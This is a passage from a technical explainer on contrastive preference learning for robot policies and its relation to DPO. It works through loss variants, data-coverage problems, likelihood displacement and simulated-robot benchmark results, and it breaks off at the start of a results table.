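Hejna and colleagues call this version CPL (KL). It scores an action by how much more probable the current policy makes it than the reference policy does, which can reverse a prediction. In the example above, if the reference policy gives the preferred segment's actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, as the current policy does, and gives the rejected segment's actions 0.1 and 0.4, the ratios of current to reference probability multiply to 1 for the preferred segment and 3 for the rejected one. At α = 1 the modelled preference is then 0.25, where plain CPL gave 0.714. The loss penalises the current policy for moving towards the rejected segment, even though the rejected actions are still fairly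 improbable.

CPL (KL) also assumes that raters judge a clip against the best policy that stays near the reference policy, rather than the best policy overall. Hejna and colleagues suggest that this might suit people who see only a fixed set of behaviours and don't imagine anything far beyond them, but they know of no earlier work that considers this. In their own experiments, the reference policy came from imitating recorded behaviour. CPL (KL) worked in many settings, although the labels followed the version of regret without a reference policy. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) later built on CPL (KL).

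For complete answers from a language model, with no discounting and each token as an action, CPL (KL) is again identical to DPO.

### Rankings and the "contrastive" in the name

A rater may order several segments instead of choosing between two. The *Plackett–Luce model* extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all the segments, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If uₖ is the discounted sum of α log π_θ over the segment in place k, the probability of a ranking of K segments is

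P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ K) = ∏ₖ exp(uₖ) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(uⱼ).

The ranking loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Suppose the example has a third segment, ranked last, whose actions' probabilities multiply to 0.08. With α = 1 and no discounting, the first choice has a probability of 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 and the second 0.12/0.20 = 0.6. The ranking therefore has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of 1.02. With only two segments, the ranking loss is the ordinary CPL loss. A ranking of K segments can also be split into K(K−1)/2 ordinary comparisons, one for each pair. In their experiments with images, Hejna and colleagues used all the pairs within each training batch, which slightly improved the results on some tasks.

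Each factor in the product compares one positive example with a group of negative ones, as in InfoNCE, a widely used loss for learning representations of data. The ranking loss is a sum of such terms, in which the negatives are all the segments ranked lower than the positive one. Hejna and colleagues describe the loss with a single negative as a case of *noise-contrastive estimation*, the family of methods that gave CPL its name.

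Noise-contrastive estimation solves a problem much like the one that Z(x) caused for DPO. Computing a probability from a model of the form p(y|x) = exp(s(x,y))/Z(x) requires a sum over every possible y. If y is the next word in a text, that sum covers the whole vocabulary at every training step. Noise-contrastive estimation avoids the sum by drawing some wrong answers from a known noise distribution p_N and training the model to distinguish the real answer from them. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, compare two ways of doing this. The older way classifies each candidate separately as real or noise, and it finds the right distribution only if the scores are already normalised up to one constant shared by all contexts. The other way ranks the real answer against the noise, using the score s(x,y) − log p_N(y). This allows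 Z(x) to differ between contexts, because all the candidates share the same x and Z(x) cancels. Ma and Collins prove that the ranking form finds the right distribution even with a single noise sample per example.

CPL has the same kind of formula as noise-contrastive estimation, and in CPL (KL) at α = 1, the reference policy takes the place of the noise distribution. But the data are different. In noise-contrastive estimation, the positive examples come from the distribution the model should learn, and a program can generate the negatives. In CPL, both segments may come from the same mediocre policy, and a person decides which is the positive. This allows the policy to become better than its data, but the proof for noise-contrastive estimation doesn't carry over, because CPL's guarantee depends on how people choose.

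Hejna and colleagues expect CPL to scale well because contrastive learning has done so with large datasets and networks. The analogy is encouraging for optimisation, since both use a stable supervised loss, but it is less informative about data. *On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence* (2024) explains that letting the negatives, or noise samples, depend on the real example makes the two harder to tell apart and the resulting model more accurate. But those negatives take almost no effort to generate, while CPL's come from human judgements.

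### If raters reward luck or a good start

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derived the same kind of loss as CPL (KL) while assuming that people judge sequences by total reward. Their result holds only for sequences that meet the three conditions under which the extra terms cancel. CPL doesn't need those conditions, but it makes a stronger assumption about how people judge sequences.

That assumption about luck came from a change Knox and colleagues made to the regret model. They first wrote regret in the simplified form that holds when each action has only one possible result. When results depend on chance, this formula can give an optimal action a higher regret than a bad one that happened to turn out well. They therefore added a correction for luck at each step, so that optimal segments would always have zero regret. The correction made the model suitable for their proof, but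 it wasn't a finding about people. They suspected that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and noted that the uncorrected formula seems to fit those who judge outcomes.

If raters do reward lucky outcomes, the CPL loss is *misspecified*, meaning that the policy that best fits their choices is generally not the best policy. In the earlier delivery example, the safe route won 58 per cent of comparisons although the risky one was better on average. Both runs start in the same place and involve a single decision, so CPL's loss for them is the same as DPO's with a reference policy that chooses each route equally often. Given the same labels, CPL also learns to take the safe route 58 per cent of the time. It would do better only if the raters ignored the outcome.

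Starting positions can cause a subtler error. Suppose a robot has two actions in each of two states. In the good state they lead to totals of 5 and 3, and in the poor state to 1 and −1. The better action's total is 2 higher in both states, so at α = 1 the best policy takes it 88 per cent of the time in either. But suppose raters compare one-step clips by these totals and ignore where the robot started. Fitting CPL to unlimited comparisons, with all six possible pairs equally common, then produces a policy that takes the better action 65 per cent of the time in the good state and 96 per cent in the poor one.

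This happens because these raters prefer nearly everything that happens in the good state. Training therefore tries to raise the probability of both actions there, but since the probabilities must sum to one, it can only make them more equal. In the poor state it tries to lower both, which makes them less equal. A network with unrestricted outputs would have fitted the same choices perfectly by learning the four totals, and a policy based on those totals would be right in both states. So the normalisation that lets CPL identify the advantages also prevents it from fitting these choices without distorting the policy. Real raters probably adjust partly for the starting state, since those in the original delivery game did so about half as much as the regret model assumes. Developers could avoid the problem by comparing only clips that begin in the same state, but CPL was meant to work without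 that restriction.

Raters also have to imagine what happens after a clip ends, and CPL assumes that they imagine the best possible continuation. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object that the resulting measure isn't regret in the usual sense, which compares the best policy with the behaviour policy that produced the clip. They define the regret of an action as V*(s) − Q^π(s,a), where Q^π is the expected total if the behaviour policy π carries on after the action.

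In the gripper example without an entropy bonus, aligning has an optimal advantage of 0 because a perfect grasp can follow. Suppose the gripper could also give up after aligning, for a reward of 0, and that the recorded policy does so half the time. Under that policy, aligning has an expected return of only −1 + 5 = 4, so its regret is 9 − 4 = 5, the same as for grabbing at once. The rater should therefore be indifferent by Cho and colleagues' definition, whereas CPL assumes a clear preference for aligning.

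Their version can still train a policy directly. With an entropy bonus, the score of an action becomes

α ( log π*(a|s) − D ),

where D is the expected discounted sum, over all later steps, of the divergence KL(π ‖ π*) between the behaviour policy and the best one. If the behaviour policy is already optimal, D is zero and the score is the same as CPL's. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, adapt this score to language models by adding a reference policy.

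Which score is better depends on what raters imagine happening next. Someone who has watched a clumsy robot for several minutes may well expect it to fumble the next grasp, but someone who sees only a two-second clip can judge by little except what a competent robot could do from there. The alternative also requires developers to record which policy produced each segment and, to estimate D, predict how that policy would have continued.

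## What goes wrong with limited data, and how is the loss corrected?

A real dataset has no comparisons for most actions, so many policies have the same CPL loss, including some that mostly take actions no rater has seen.

### Three actions, two of them compared

Hejna and colleagues illustrate this with one state and three actions. Raters compare action 1 with action 2 and never see action 3. If they prefer action 1 in c₁ comparisons and action 2 in c₂, the loss is lowest when

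α log( π(1) / π(2) ) = log( c₁ / c₂ ).

Comparing two actions fixes only the ratio of their probabilities. If raters prefer the two actions equally often, the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both predict every choice with probability one half, so they fit the data equally well. But the second policy takes the third, unseen action 80 per cent of the time.

Normalisation prevents this kind of shift only if the comparisons cover every action. Here the second policy lowers the log-probabilities of both compared actions by 1.61, and the probability they lose goes to the third action.

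If the raters all prefer action 1, the data constrain the policy even less. The loss approaches zero as the probability of action 2 does, whatever nonzero probability action 1 keeps. DPO has the same weakness. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that, when each answer has its own parameter, the policies with the lowest DPO loss include some that put nearly all their probability on answers absent from the training data.

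### Counting the constraints

For larger problems, a matrix X can represent the comparisons, with one row per comparison and one column per state-action pair. An entry is γᵗ if the pair occurs at step t of the preferred segment, −γᵗ if it occurs at step t of the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. If ℓ is the vector of all log-probabilities log π(a|s), the loss depends on the policy only through αXℓ. Adding any vector u with Xu = 0 to ℓ therefore leaves the loss unchanged. These vectors form the *null space* of X.

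In the three-action case, every row is (1, −1, 0) or its negative, so the null space contains (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The action probabilities must sum to 1, so the equally good policies form a single line from (0.5, 0.5, 0) almost to (0, 0, 1).

The null space is much larger in practice. One of Hejna and colleagues' robot datasets has 20,000 segments of 64 steps and 10,000 comparisons, so there are at most 10,000 independent constraints on 1.28 million recorded actions. In another dataset, they labelled all 3.1 million pairs from 2,500 segments. Those labels still impose at most 2,499 independent constraints on 160,000 recorded actions, because the row for A against C is the sum of the rows for A against B and B against C. These action counts exclude actions that the robot could have taken but didn't.

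The loss is convex in the policy's log-probabilities, so in those terms it has no false minima. It isn't convex in the weights of a neural network, because the log-probabilities depend on the weights nonlinearly. Even in the log-probabilities, it isn't *strictly* convex, so different policies can have the same lowest loss. Which of them training finds depends on the starting policy and on how the network generalises.

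### Giving the rejected segment less weight

Hejna and colleagues' main correction multiplies the rejected segment's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( Σ₊ γᵗ α log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) − λ Σ₋ γᵗ α log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ) ].

In an earlier example, the action probabilities multiplied to 0.3 for the preferred segment and 0.12 for the rejected one. Now suppose the policy makes both segments ten times less likely.

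| Products of probabilities | Ordinary loss | Loss with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.12 | 0.336 | 0.77 |
| 0.03 and 0.012 | 0.336 | 1.54 |

The ordinary loss stays the same because the two reductions cancel. With λ = 0.5, only half of the rejected segment's reduction counts, so moving away from both segments raises the loss. In the three-action case with α = 1, the average loss becomes 0.88 for the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 1.43 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), and the first policy is now the only one that minimizes it.

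If two segments are nearly identical, the gradient of the ordinary loss pushes one up and the other down, and the two pushes almost cancel. With λ = 0.5, half of the upward push remains, so the policy partly imitates what the segments have in common.

With this correction, the policy with the lowest loss is no longer exactly the raters' best policy, even with unlimited data. When raters prefer the better of two actions 73 per cent of the time, λ = 0.5 changes the ratio of the policy's probability of choosing the better action to that of choosing the worse one. The ratio rises from 2.7 to 3 at α = 1, and falls from about 22,000 to about 95 at α = 0.1. Even the second change has little effect on behaviour, since the policy still chooses the better action 99 per cent of the time.

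λ does not remove every bad solution. If all raters prefer action 1 to action 2, the policy can still bring the loss close to zero by almost never taking action 2, while giving most of its probability to action 3.

### Where λ came from

Hejna and colleagues adapted λ from direct preference-based policy optimisation (DPPO), which An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. DPPO has no model of rewards or regret. It starts from the idea that a good policy should act more like the preferred segment than like the rejected one. At each step of a segment, it measures the distance between the recorded action and the action the policy would take, and averages over the steps. If d₊ and d₋ are the average distances from the preferred and rejected segments, the policy's score is

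log σ( λd₋ − d₊ ).

Without λ, a policy at distances of 1 and 2 from the preferred and rejected segments would score the same as one at distances of 11 and 12, although the second policy resembles neither segment. With λ = 0.5, the first policy scores −0.69 and the second −5.01.

An and colleagues had only 100 to 500 human comparisons per task but many more unlabelled recordings. They therefore trained a preference predictor, a network that takes two whole segments and estimates which one a person would prefer, and used it to label pairs from the unlabelled data. The policy then learned from those labels without reinforcement learning. Unlike a reward model, the predictor doesn't have to divide a judgement among individual steps.

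With so few labels, the predictor could give very different answers for two almost identical segments. An and colleagues therefore added a smoothness term to its training. This term pulls the prediction towards 50 per cent when two segments from the same trajectory overlap heavily. On a simulated hopping robot, both this term and λ were important for good performance, though their exact strengths mattered less. One weakness is that DPPO rounds every prediction to a definite choice, so a 51 per cent prediction counts as much as a 99 per cent one. Hejna and colleagues used the predictor in their own tests with human preferences.

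### When log-probability is squared error

The two methods are closer than their derivations suggest. For the MetaWorld robot tasks, Hejna and colleagues used a policy that outputs the centre μ(s) of a bell curve (a Gaussian) with a fixed width. If v is the variance in each direction, then

log π(a|s) = −‖a − μ(s)‖² / (2v) + constant.

The constant depends only on v and the number of action dimensions. Setting v = 1/2 and dropping the constant leaves −‖a − μ(s)‖², the negative squared error, which is what Hejna and colleagues computed. Raising an action's probability means moving the centre closer to it. The quantity inside the logistic function becomes, without discounting,

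α ( λ Σ₋ ‖aₜ − μ(sₜ)‖² − Σ₊ ‖aₜ − μ(sₜ)‖² ).

This is DPPO's score with summed squared distances instead of average distances, plus a temperature. Unlike DPPO, this method has a reason for its formula and conditions under which it finds the right policy, both of which come from the regret model.

Squared errors also make the problem of unseen actions easier to see. Suppose that in one state the preferred action is a force of 1 and the rejected action is a force of 0. Without λ, the expression above is α(2μ − 1), which grows without limit as μ increases, so training would keep pushing the force further past 1. With λ = 0.5, the expression peaks at μ = 2, so the policy still overshoots, but by a finite amount. With λ = 0.75, the peak is at μ = 4. In a state that only rejected segments visit, even λ sets no limit, and μ can move away from the rejected action in either direction. There, the weights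 that the network shares between states and stopping training early have to limit how far the policy moves.

### Imitation as an anchor

Hejna and colleagues tried two other versions of the loss. CPL (BC) drops λ and adds a behaviour-cloning term,

−β E[ log π_θ(a|s) ],

which rewards the policy for imitating recorded actions. They derive it from a limit on the divergence between the behaviour policy and the learned one, and set the weight β to 1. For a Gaussian policy of fixed width this is ordinary regression on the recorded actions. Unlike λ, the term keeps pulling at full strength however well the policy already predicts the raters' choices.

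The other version is CPL (KL). Its reference policy does not by itself keep the learned policy near the data, because the loss compares only recorded actions. In the three-action case, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) still have the same loss under a reference policy that gives each action a probability of one third. Hejna and colleagues therefore kept a λ of 0.75 in this version. Of the three corrections, λ alone worked best in their experiments.

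Contrastive Preference Learning also trained the policy to imitate the recorded segments before using the preferences. This helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The paper suggests that imitation helps where unfamiliar actions do serious damage.

### Why preferred behaviour can become less likely

Imitation first has a side effect that puzzled many users of DPO. The gap between preferred and rejected answers widens as intended, yet the probability of *both* often falls. Rafailov and colleagues explain this in *From r to Q* with an identity. Averaged over actions from the reference policy,

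E[ α log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) ] = −α KL( π_ref ‖ π ).

The right-hand side is zero at the start, when the two policies are equal, and negative whenever they differ. In the earlier example with three answers, the reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 became 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. The average log-ratio under the reference policy is −0.33, even though the best answer became much more likely.

So the identity requires likelihood to fall on average, not for preferred answers in particular. The fall affects preferred answers too because developers often create the reference policy by fine-tuning on them, which makes them typical of what it produces. Fine-tuning has already made these answers as likely as it can, so any further change tends to make them less likely.

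As Rafailov and colleagues expected, the log-ratios of preferred and rejected summaries both fell during DPO when the model had first been trained by imitation. Without imitation, the log-ratios of the preferred summaries stayed above zero. CPL behaved similarly on a task in which a robot arm picks objects from a bin, where α log π fell after imitation and rose without it.

Imitation can't be the whole explanation for the fall in the preferred answer's probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall *likelihood displacement* and produced it in models that had not gone through the imitation phase. They trained on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. They attribute the effect to the network representing the two answers similarly, so that lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers that of the preferred one.

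A drop in the preferred answer's likelihood does no harm if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". But when Razin and colleagues trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they tried to use DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so making one refusal less likely made others less likely too.

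Adding an imitation term on the preferred answers prevented this drop. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar internal representations worked better and raised the refusal rate further. Mathematics is also a concern because few answers to a problem are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

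Several theoretical papers trace the problem to the loss itself. *C2-DPO* (2025) points out that each comparison involves two unknown probabilities but gives only one constraint on them. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Under that objective, the best policy gives each answer in the dataset at most 37 per cent of its reference probability if some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. The paper's remedy, SquaredPO, raises an answer's temperature as its probability falls. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) instead restores a penalty over all possible answers, which it has to approximate because there are too many to list.

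A model can lose accuracy even when the preferred answers stay likely. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, used DPO with an imitation term to train a model with 4 billion parameters on questions about company filings. The likelihood of the preferred answers stayed about level, and over 96 per cent of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected answers came from making the rejected ones less likely. Accuracy at extracting facts hardly changed, but accuracy at sorting queries into categories, a task the preference data didn't cover, fell by 30 percentage points. Yuan didn't train a version without the imitation term, so the cause of the loss is unknown.

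All this evidence of harm comes from language models. For robots, Rafailov and colleagues show the trend but not its consequences. But displacement is more likely to do harm in a robot than in a chatbot, because an unfamiliar movement can lead to states that the recordings don't cover, where the policy has learned nothing reliable.

### The training recipe

Hejna and colleagues released their code and datasets. For robots that observe positions rather than camera images, training goes as follows.

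1. Cut segments of 64 steps at random from recorded behaviour, and collect comparisons between them.
2. Train the policy for 200,000 steps to imitate the actions in all the segments, preferred and rejected. The network has two hidden layers of 512 units.
3. Draw a batch of 96 comparisons. For each segment, add up the negative squared errors between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. There is no discounting (γ = 1).
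4. Multiply the rejected segment's sum by λ = 0.5, subtract it from the preferred segment's sum, and multiply the result by α = 0.1. The loss is −log σ of this number.
5. Update the network with a learning rate of 0.0001 and return to step 3, until the total including imitation reaches 500,000 steps.
6. Every 5,000 steps, run the policy for 25 episodes, and stop before it begins to overfit.

The loss needs no simulator, but choosing when to stop training requires trial runs, either in simulation or on a real robot. On a drawer-opening task, CPL worked reasonably well at every value of the hyperparameters α and λ that Hejna and colleagues tried, though they think tuning λ in particular would have improved its performance.

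Hejna and colleagues list the memory needed for long segments as a limitation. The loss needs the policy's output at every step of both segments, so a batch of 96 comparisons involves 12,288 states. When each state is a camera image, the graphics processor has to hold the network's intermediate results for thousands of images at once, and doubling the segment length doubles that number. For images, Hejna and colleagues reduced the batch to 48 comparisons, or 32 when every pair of segments had a label. A program could save memory by first computing the modelled preference P for each pair and then adding up the gradient a few steps at a time, but it would have to run the network twice.

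## How well does contrastive preference learning control simulated robots?

In Hejna and colleagues' original experiments, CPL controlled a simulated robot arm better than imitation did, and usually better than reinforcement learning on a learned reward. Cho and colleagues later ran the same tasks with new recordings and labels, and CPL had the lowest average success rate of the four methods they compared.

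### Six tasks for a robot arm

All six tasks come from MetaWorld, a collection of manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm. The arm has to move an object between bins, press a button, open a door, open a drawer, slide a plate to a target or sweep an object into a hole. MetaWorld normally hides the goal's position from the policy, but Hejna and colleagues made it visible. They also varied the arm's starting position.

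Hejna and colleagues needed recordings that left room for improvement. For each task, they trained a policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the entropy bonus, until it succeeded about half the time. They then recorded 2,500 episodes with random noise added to the policy's actions, but the success rates in these recordings ranged from 16 per cent on the button task to 60 per cent on the drawer task.

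They cut the recordings into segments and built two kinds of dataset from them. The *dense* data have a comparison for every possible pair of 2,500 segments. The *sparse* data have 20,000 segments but only 10,000 comparisons, one for every two segments. The policy's input was either the positions of the arm and objects ("states") or small camera images.

CPL was compared with three main methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates all the segments and then only the preferred ones, so it never learns what to avoid. P-IQL fits a reward model to the comparisons and then applies Implicit Q-Learning, which estimates values from recorded actions and imitates the better ones. Its code came from Inverse Preference Learning, which a later section covers. PPO also optimises a learned reward, but it has to run its policy in the simulator. This added 3.84 million steps, bringing its total data to 25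 times the size of the dense dataset and four times the size of the sparse one.

This table gives the success rates, in per cent, for policies that saw states and learned from dense comparisons.

| Task | Recordings | SFT | P-IQL | PPO | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 55.6 | 66.9 | 70.6 | 83.7 | 80.0 |
| Button Press | 15.6 | 21.6 | 16.2 | 22.7 | 24.5 |
| Door Open | 54.0 | 63.3 | 69.0 | 79.3 | 80.0 |
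| Drawer Open | 60.1 | 62.6 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 83.6 |
| Plate Slide | 34.4 | 41.6 | 49.6 | 51.5 | 61.1 |
| Sweep Into | 42.3 | 51.9 | 60.6 | 55.3 | 70.4 |

CPL beat P-IQL on every task and PPO on all but Bin Picking. It succeeded 67 per cent of the time on average, compared with 49 per cent for a policy trained to imitate only the top 5 per cent of recorded episodes, chosen by the true reward.

The lead over P-IQL was smaller in the other settings. These are averages over the six tasks.

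| Data | SFT | P-IQL | PPO | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, dense | 51.3 | 56.2 | 59.9 | 66.6 |
| States, sparse | 51.4 | 63.1 | 59.6 | 67.9 |
| Images, dense | 53.3 | 61.5 | not tested | 64.5 |
| Images, sparse | 53.9 | 64.9 | not tested | 65.4 |

With sparse comparisons and images, P-IQL did slightly better than CPL on four of the six tasks. CPL had a tiny lead on average because of its results on Button Press and Plate Slide. Images helped P-IQL more than CPL. Hejna and colleagues think this is because they could train on randomly shifted copies of each image, a technique that makes value estimates more reliable and has no equivalent for lists of positions.

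Hejna and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning PPO and found it very sensitive to the size of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Its modest results may therefore reflect how hard PPO is to tune on these tasks more than a general weakness of learned rewards.

### Why dense comparisons helped

To isolate the effect of more labels, Hejna and colleagues used the same 5,000 segments and raised the number of comparisons per segment from 2 to 16. CPL improved on every task except Plate Slide. P-IQL improved less and sometimes got worse.

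The CPL paper suggests that a contrastive loss benefits from many pairings of the same segment because some pairs will be especially informative. This fits CPL's need for varied comparisons to assign credit to individual actions.

P-IQL probably declined because its reward model was trained too briefly for the larger datasets. Hejna and colleagues tuned every method on 10,000 comparisons and kept the same settings for the dense datasets, which contain millions. On Door Open, the reward model fitted the labels almost perfectly with 2 comparisons per segment, but with 16 its loss ended near 0.16. Some of CPL's ten-point lead on dense state data may therefore come from this undertraining. Hejna and colleagues still count it against P-IQL, because a method with more parts has more settings to retune when the data change.

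The difference in cost is less ambiguous. P-IQL trains a reward model, two kinds of value function and a policy, while CPL trains only the policy. For 200,000 training steps on images with one graphics card, the figures were:

| | Parameters | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| P-IQL | 9.6 million | 16.5 hours |
| CPL | 2.1 million | 10.2 hours |

### Labels from an oracle, scores from the peak

Hejna and colleagues labelled the MetaWorld comparisons by computer instead of using human raters. They trained another SAC policy until it always succeeded, then used its value estimates to calculate each segment's regret. The labels therefore followed the preference model that CPL assumes. Raters who reward luck or a good starting position would have given different labels, and these experiments can't show how much that would have reduced CPL's performance.

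P-IQL assumes that preferences are based on partial return, and these labels were not. The mismatch does limited harm, because P-IQL then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which also works as a reward. Hejna and colleagues argue that P-IQL should even do better with such labels, but that holds only if the approximation is good.

The labels were also noisier than "oracle" suggests. Hejna and colleagues compared four ways of estimating regret on four tasks. The four are equivalent in theory, but the one they chose, which combines the rewards in a segment with the values of its first and last states, agreed with the other three on only 59 to 74 per cent of comparisons. It agreed on 61 to 74 per cent with α log π for the oracle's own policy, the quantity that CPL substitutes for the advantage. Many disagreements may concern segments of nearly equal quality, where a wrong label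 does little harm. Even so, CPL learned good policies from labels that matched its model only roughly.

The scoring method also favours CPL. Hejna and colleagues tested each policy for 25 episodes at regular intervals during training. They averaged the results over eight neighbouring tests and then over three or four training runs, and reported the highest point of the resulting curve. Supervised methods such as CPL can overfit if training continues too long, while P-IQL tends to stabilise. Reporting the peak hides any later decline and assumes that developers can tell when to stop training.

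The peak also includes some luck. Each point on a state-based curve summarises 800 episodes, so its sampling error is about 1.8 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time. If the true success rate stayed level across a dozen separate points, the highest would still overshoot it by about 3 percentage points. This inflates every method's score, so it affects the absolute numbers more than large gaps between methods, but a lead of one percentage point is weak evidence that one method is better.

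### A hundred human comparisons

Hejna and colleagues ran one test with human judgements, on two simulated robots from the D4RL benchmark, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker. The "medium-expert" datasets mix recordings of a mediocre policy and an expert one, and the "medium-replay" datasets contain everything a mediocre policy did while it was learning. People had labelled 100 comparisons for each medium-expert dataset and 500 for each medium-replay dataset.

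There are too few labelled pairs to train CPL directly, so Hejna and colleagues used An and colleagues' preference predictor to label many more. They compared CPL with P-IQL and with Preference Transformer, which learns a reward with a transformer network and then applies the same reinforcement learning algorithm as P-IQL. Scores are normalised so that an expert gets about 100.

| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
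|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL won by 20 points on one dataset and lost by 28 on another. Its average score of 84.8 is between P-IQL's 80.1 and Preference Transformer's 88.1.

Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels for Walker's medium-replay data don't follow the regret model because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. The people who collected the labels told them how it was done. The explanation is plausible, but nobody checked it by collecting ordinary judgements on the same clips. If it is right, the result shows how much worse CPL can perform when raters' judgements don't fit the regret model. The predictor also complicates matters, because an error in it would spread to all the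 labels it generated.

### When clips come from different policies

All the MetaWorld recordings for a given task came from a single half-trained policy. Real collections usually mix recordings from good and bad operators, old and new software, and deliberate tests. Cho and colleagues designed Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL) for such mixtures. PPL measures an action's regret as V*(s) − Q^π(s,a), where π is the behaviour policy that produced the clip. CPL instead uses the optimal advantage, which assumes optimal behaviour after the action.

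They call the resulting problem *likelihood mismatch*. Suppose a good policy gets a reward of 20 by going to one state, and a poor policy gets 10 by going to another because it handles the first state badly. A learner that doesn't know there were two policies sees contradictory evidence about which state is better. It attributes the contradiction to randomness in the environment rather than to the policies' difference in skill.

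CPL has no model of the environment, so the mistake appears directly in its action probabilities. In the earlier gripper example, a clumsy policy that gives up half the time after aligning gains nothing over grabbing at once. Suppose raters judge by Cho and colleagues' regret, and half the clips of aligning come from this policy and half from a competent one. Ignoring entropy bonuses, raters prefer aligning 99 per cent of the time when the competent policy did it and 50 per cent of the time when the clumsy one did. CPL is trained on the pooled preferences, so at α = 1 it learns to align 75 per cent of the time, while the best policy would do so more than 99 per cent of the time.

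### Measuring regret without values

To train a policy directly, PPL has to express Q^π through action probabilities, as CPL does with the optimal advantage. Cho and colleagues prove a theorem that makes this possible. Take any action a in state s. Its immediate reward is the same whoever acts next, so the optimal policy and the behaviour policy differ only in what follows:

Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) = γ E[ V*(s′) − V^π(s′) ].

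With the entropy bonus, V^π(s′) is the average of Q^π(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′) over the actions a′ that π takes. Also, V*(s′) equals Q*(s′,a′) − α log π*(a′|s′) for every action. Subtracting gives

V*(s′) − V^π(s′) = E_π[ Q*(s′,a′) − Q^π(s′,a′) ] + α KL( π(·|s′) ‖ π*(·|s′) ).

The right-hand side contains the same kind of gap in Q-values, one step later. Substituting repeatedly leaves only the divergences:

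Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) = α E[ Σ γˡ KL( π(·|sₗ) ‖ π*(·|sₗ) ) ].

The sum starts one step after the action (l = 1), and the average is over futures in which π chooses the later actions. Cho and colleagues call this quantity a *sequential* KL divergence. It contains no reward term, so the two policies are enough to calculate how much worse one does than the other.

The formula holds in the gripper example. At α = 1, the best policy almost always closes the gripper after aligning, and gives up with a probability of about 0.00005. The clumsy policy does each half the time, and the divergence between the two policies is 4.31. Calculated from rewards, the value of aligning is 9.00 under the best policy and 4.69 under the clumsy one, where the 4.69 includes an entropy bonus of 0.69 for choosing evenly between the two actions. These values also differ by 4.31.

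PPL's loss puts the following difference inside the logistic function:

α Σ₊ [ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) − Dₜ ] − α Σ₋ [ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) − Dₜ ].

Dₜ is the sequential divergence, after step t, between the policy that produced the segment and the policy being trained. Without Dₜ, the loss would be the undiscounted CPL loss. Cho and colleagues call the added part *contrastive KL regularisation*. It moves the learned policy towards the policy that produced the preferred segment and away from the one that produced the rejected segment.

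An exact calculation would need new trial runs from every step of every segment. Cho and colleagues instead make a rough estimate, using the rest of the recorded segment as the only trial run. They look only L steps ahead, drop the discounting, and divide the sum by L. With L = 0, the method is the same as CPL. They also keep CPL's correction, which gives the rejected segment half weight.

When nobody knows which policy made a recording, as is often the case, PPL uses *pseudo-labels*, which assume that the behaviour policy always takes exactly the recorded action. Each divergence then reduces to −log π_θ of a recorded action. Apart from the opening steps, this version is CPL with α doubled, because at each step it adds the average log-probability of the next L recorded actions. With L = 10, the weight on an action rises from 1 for the first action to 2 for the eleventh and stays there.

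### CPL falls behind on new data

Cho and colleagues first ran CPL's published code on Hejna and colleagues' own datasets, using states.

| Average over six tasks | CPL, as published | CPL, repeated | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 66.6 | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| Sparse | 67.9 | 61.9 | 63.1 |

Most individual scores in the repeated experiments were close to the published ones, but Plate Slide scored 45.3 per cent with dense comparisons and 41.1 with sparse ones, compared with the 61.1 and 56.4 that Hejna and colleagues reported. Bin Picking's average with sparse comparisons was also lower, at 69.1, but its results varied so much between runs that the difference is hard to interpret. CPL's overall average with sparse comparisons in the repeated experiments was slightly below the 63.1 that Hejna and colleagues reported for P-IQL, so CPL's advantage is less certain with sparse comparisons than with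 dense ones.

They then recorded new datasets. The "homogeneous" ones came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and the "heterogeneous" ones added recordings from policies that succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. The table gives the average success rates.

| Data | SFT | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
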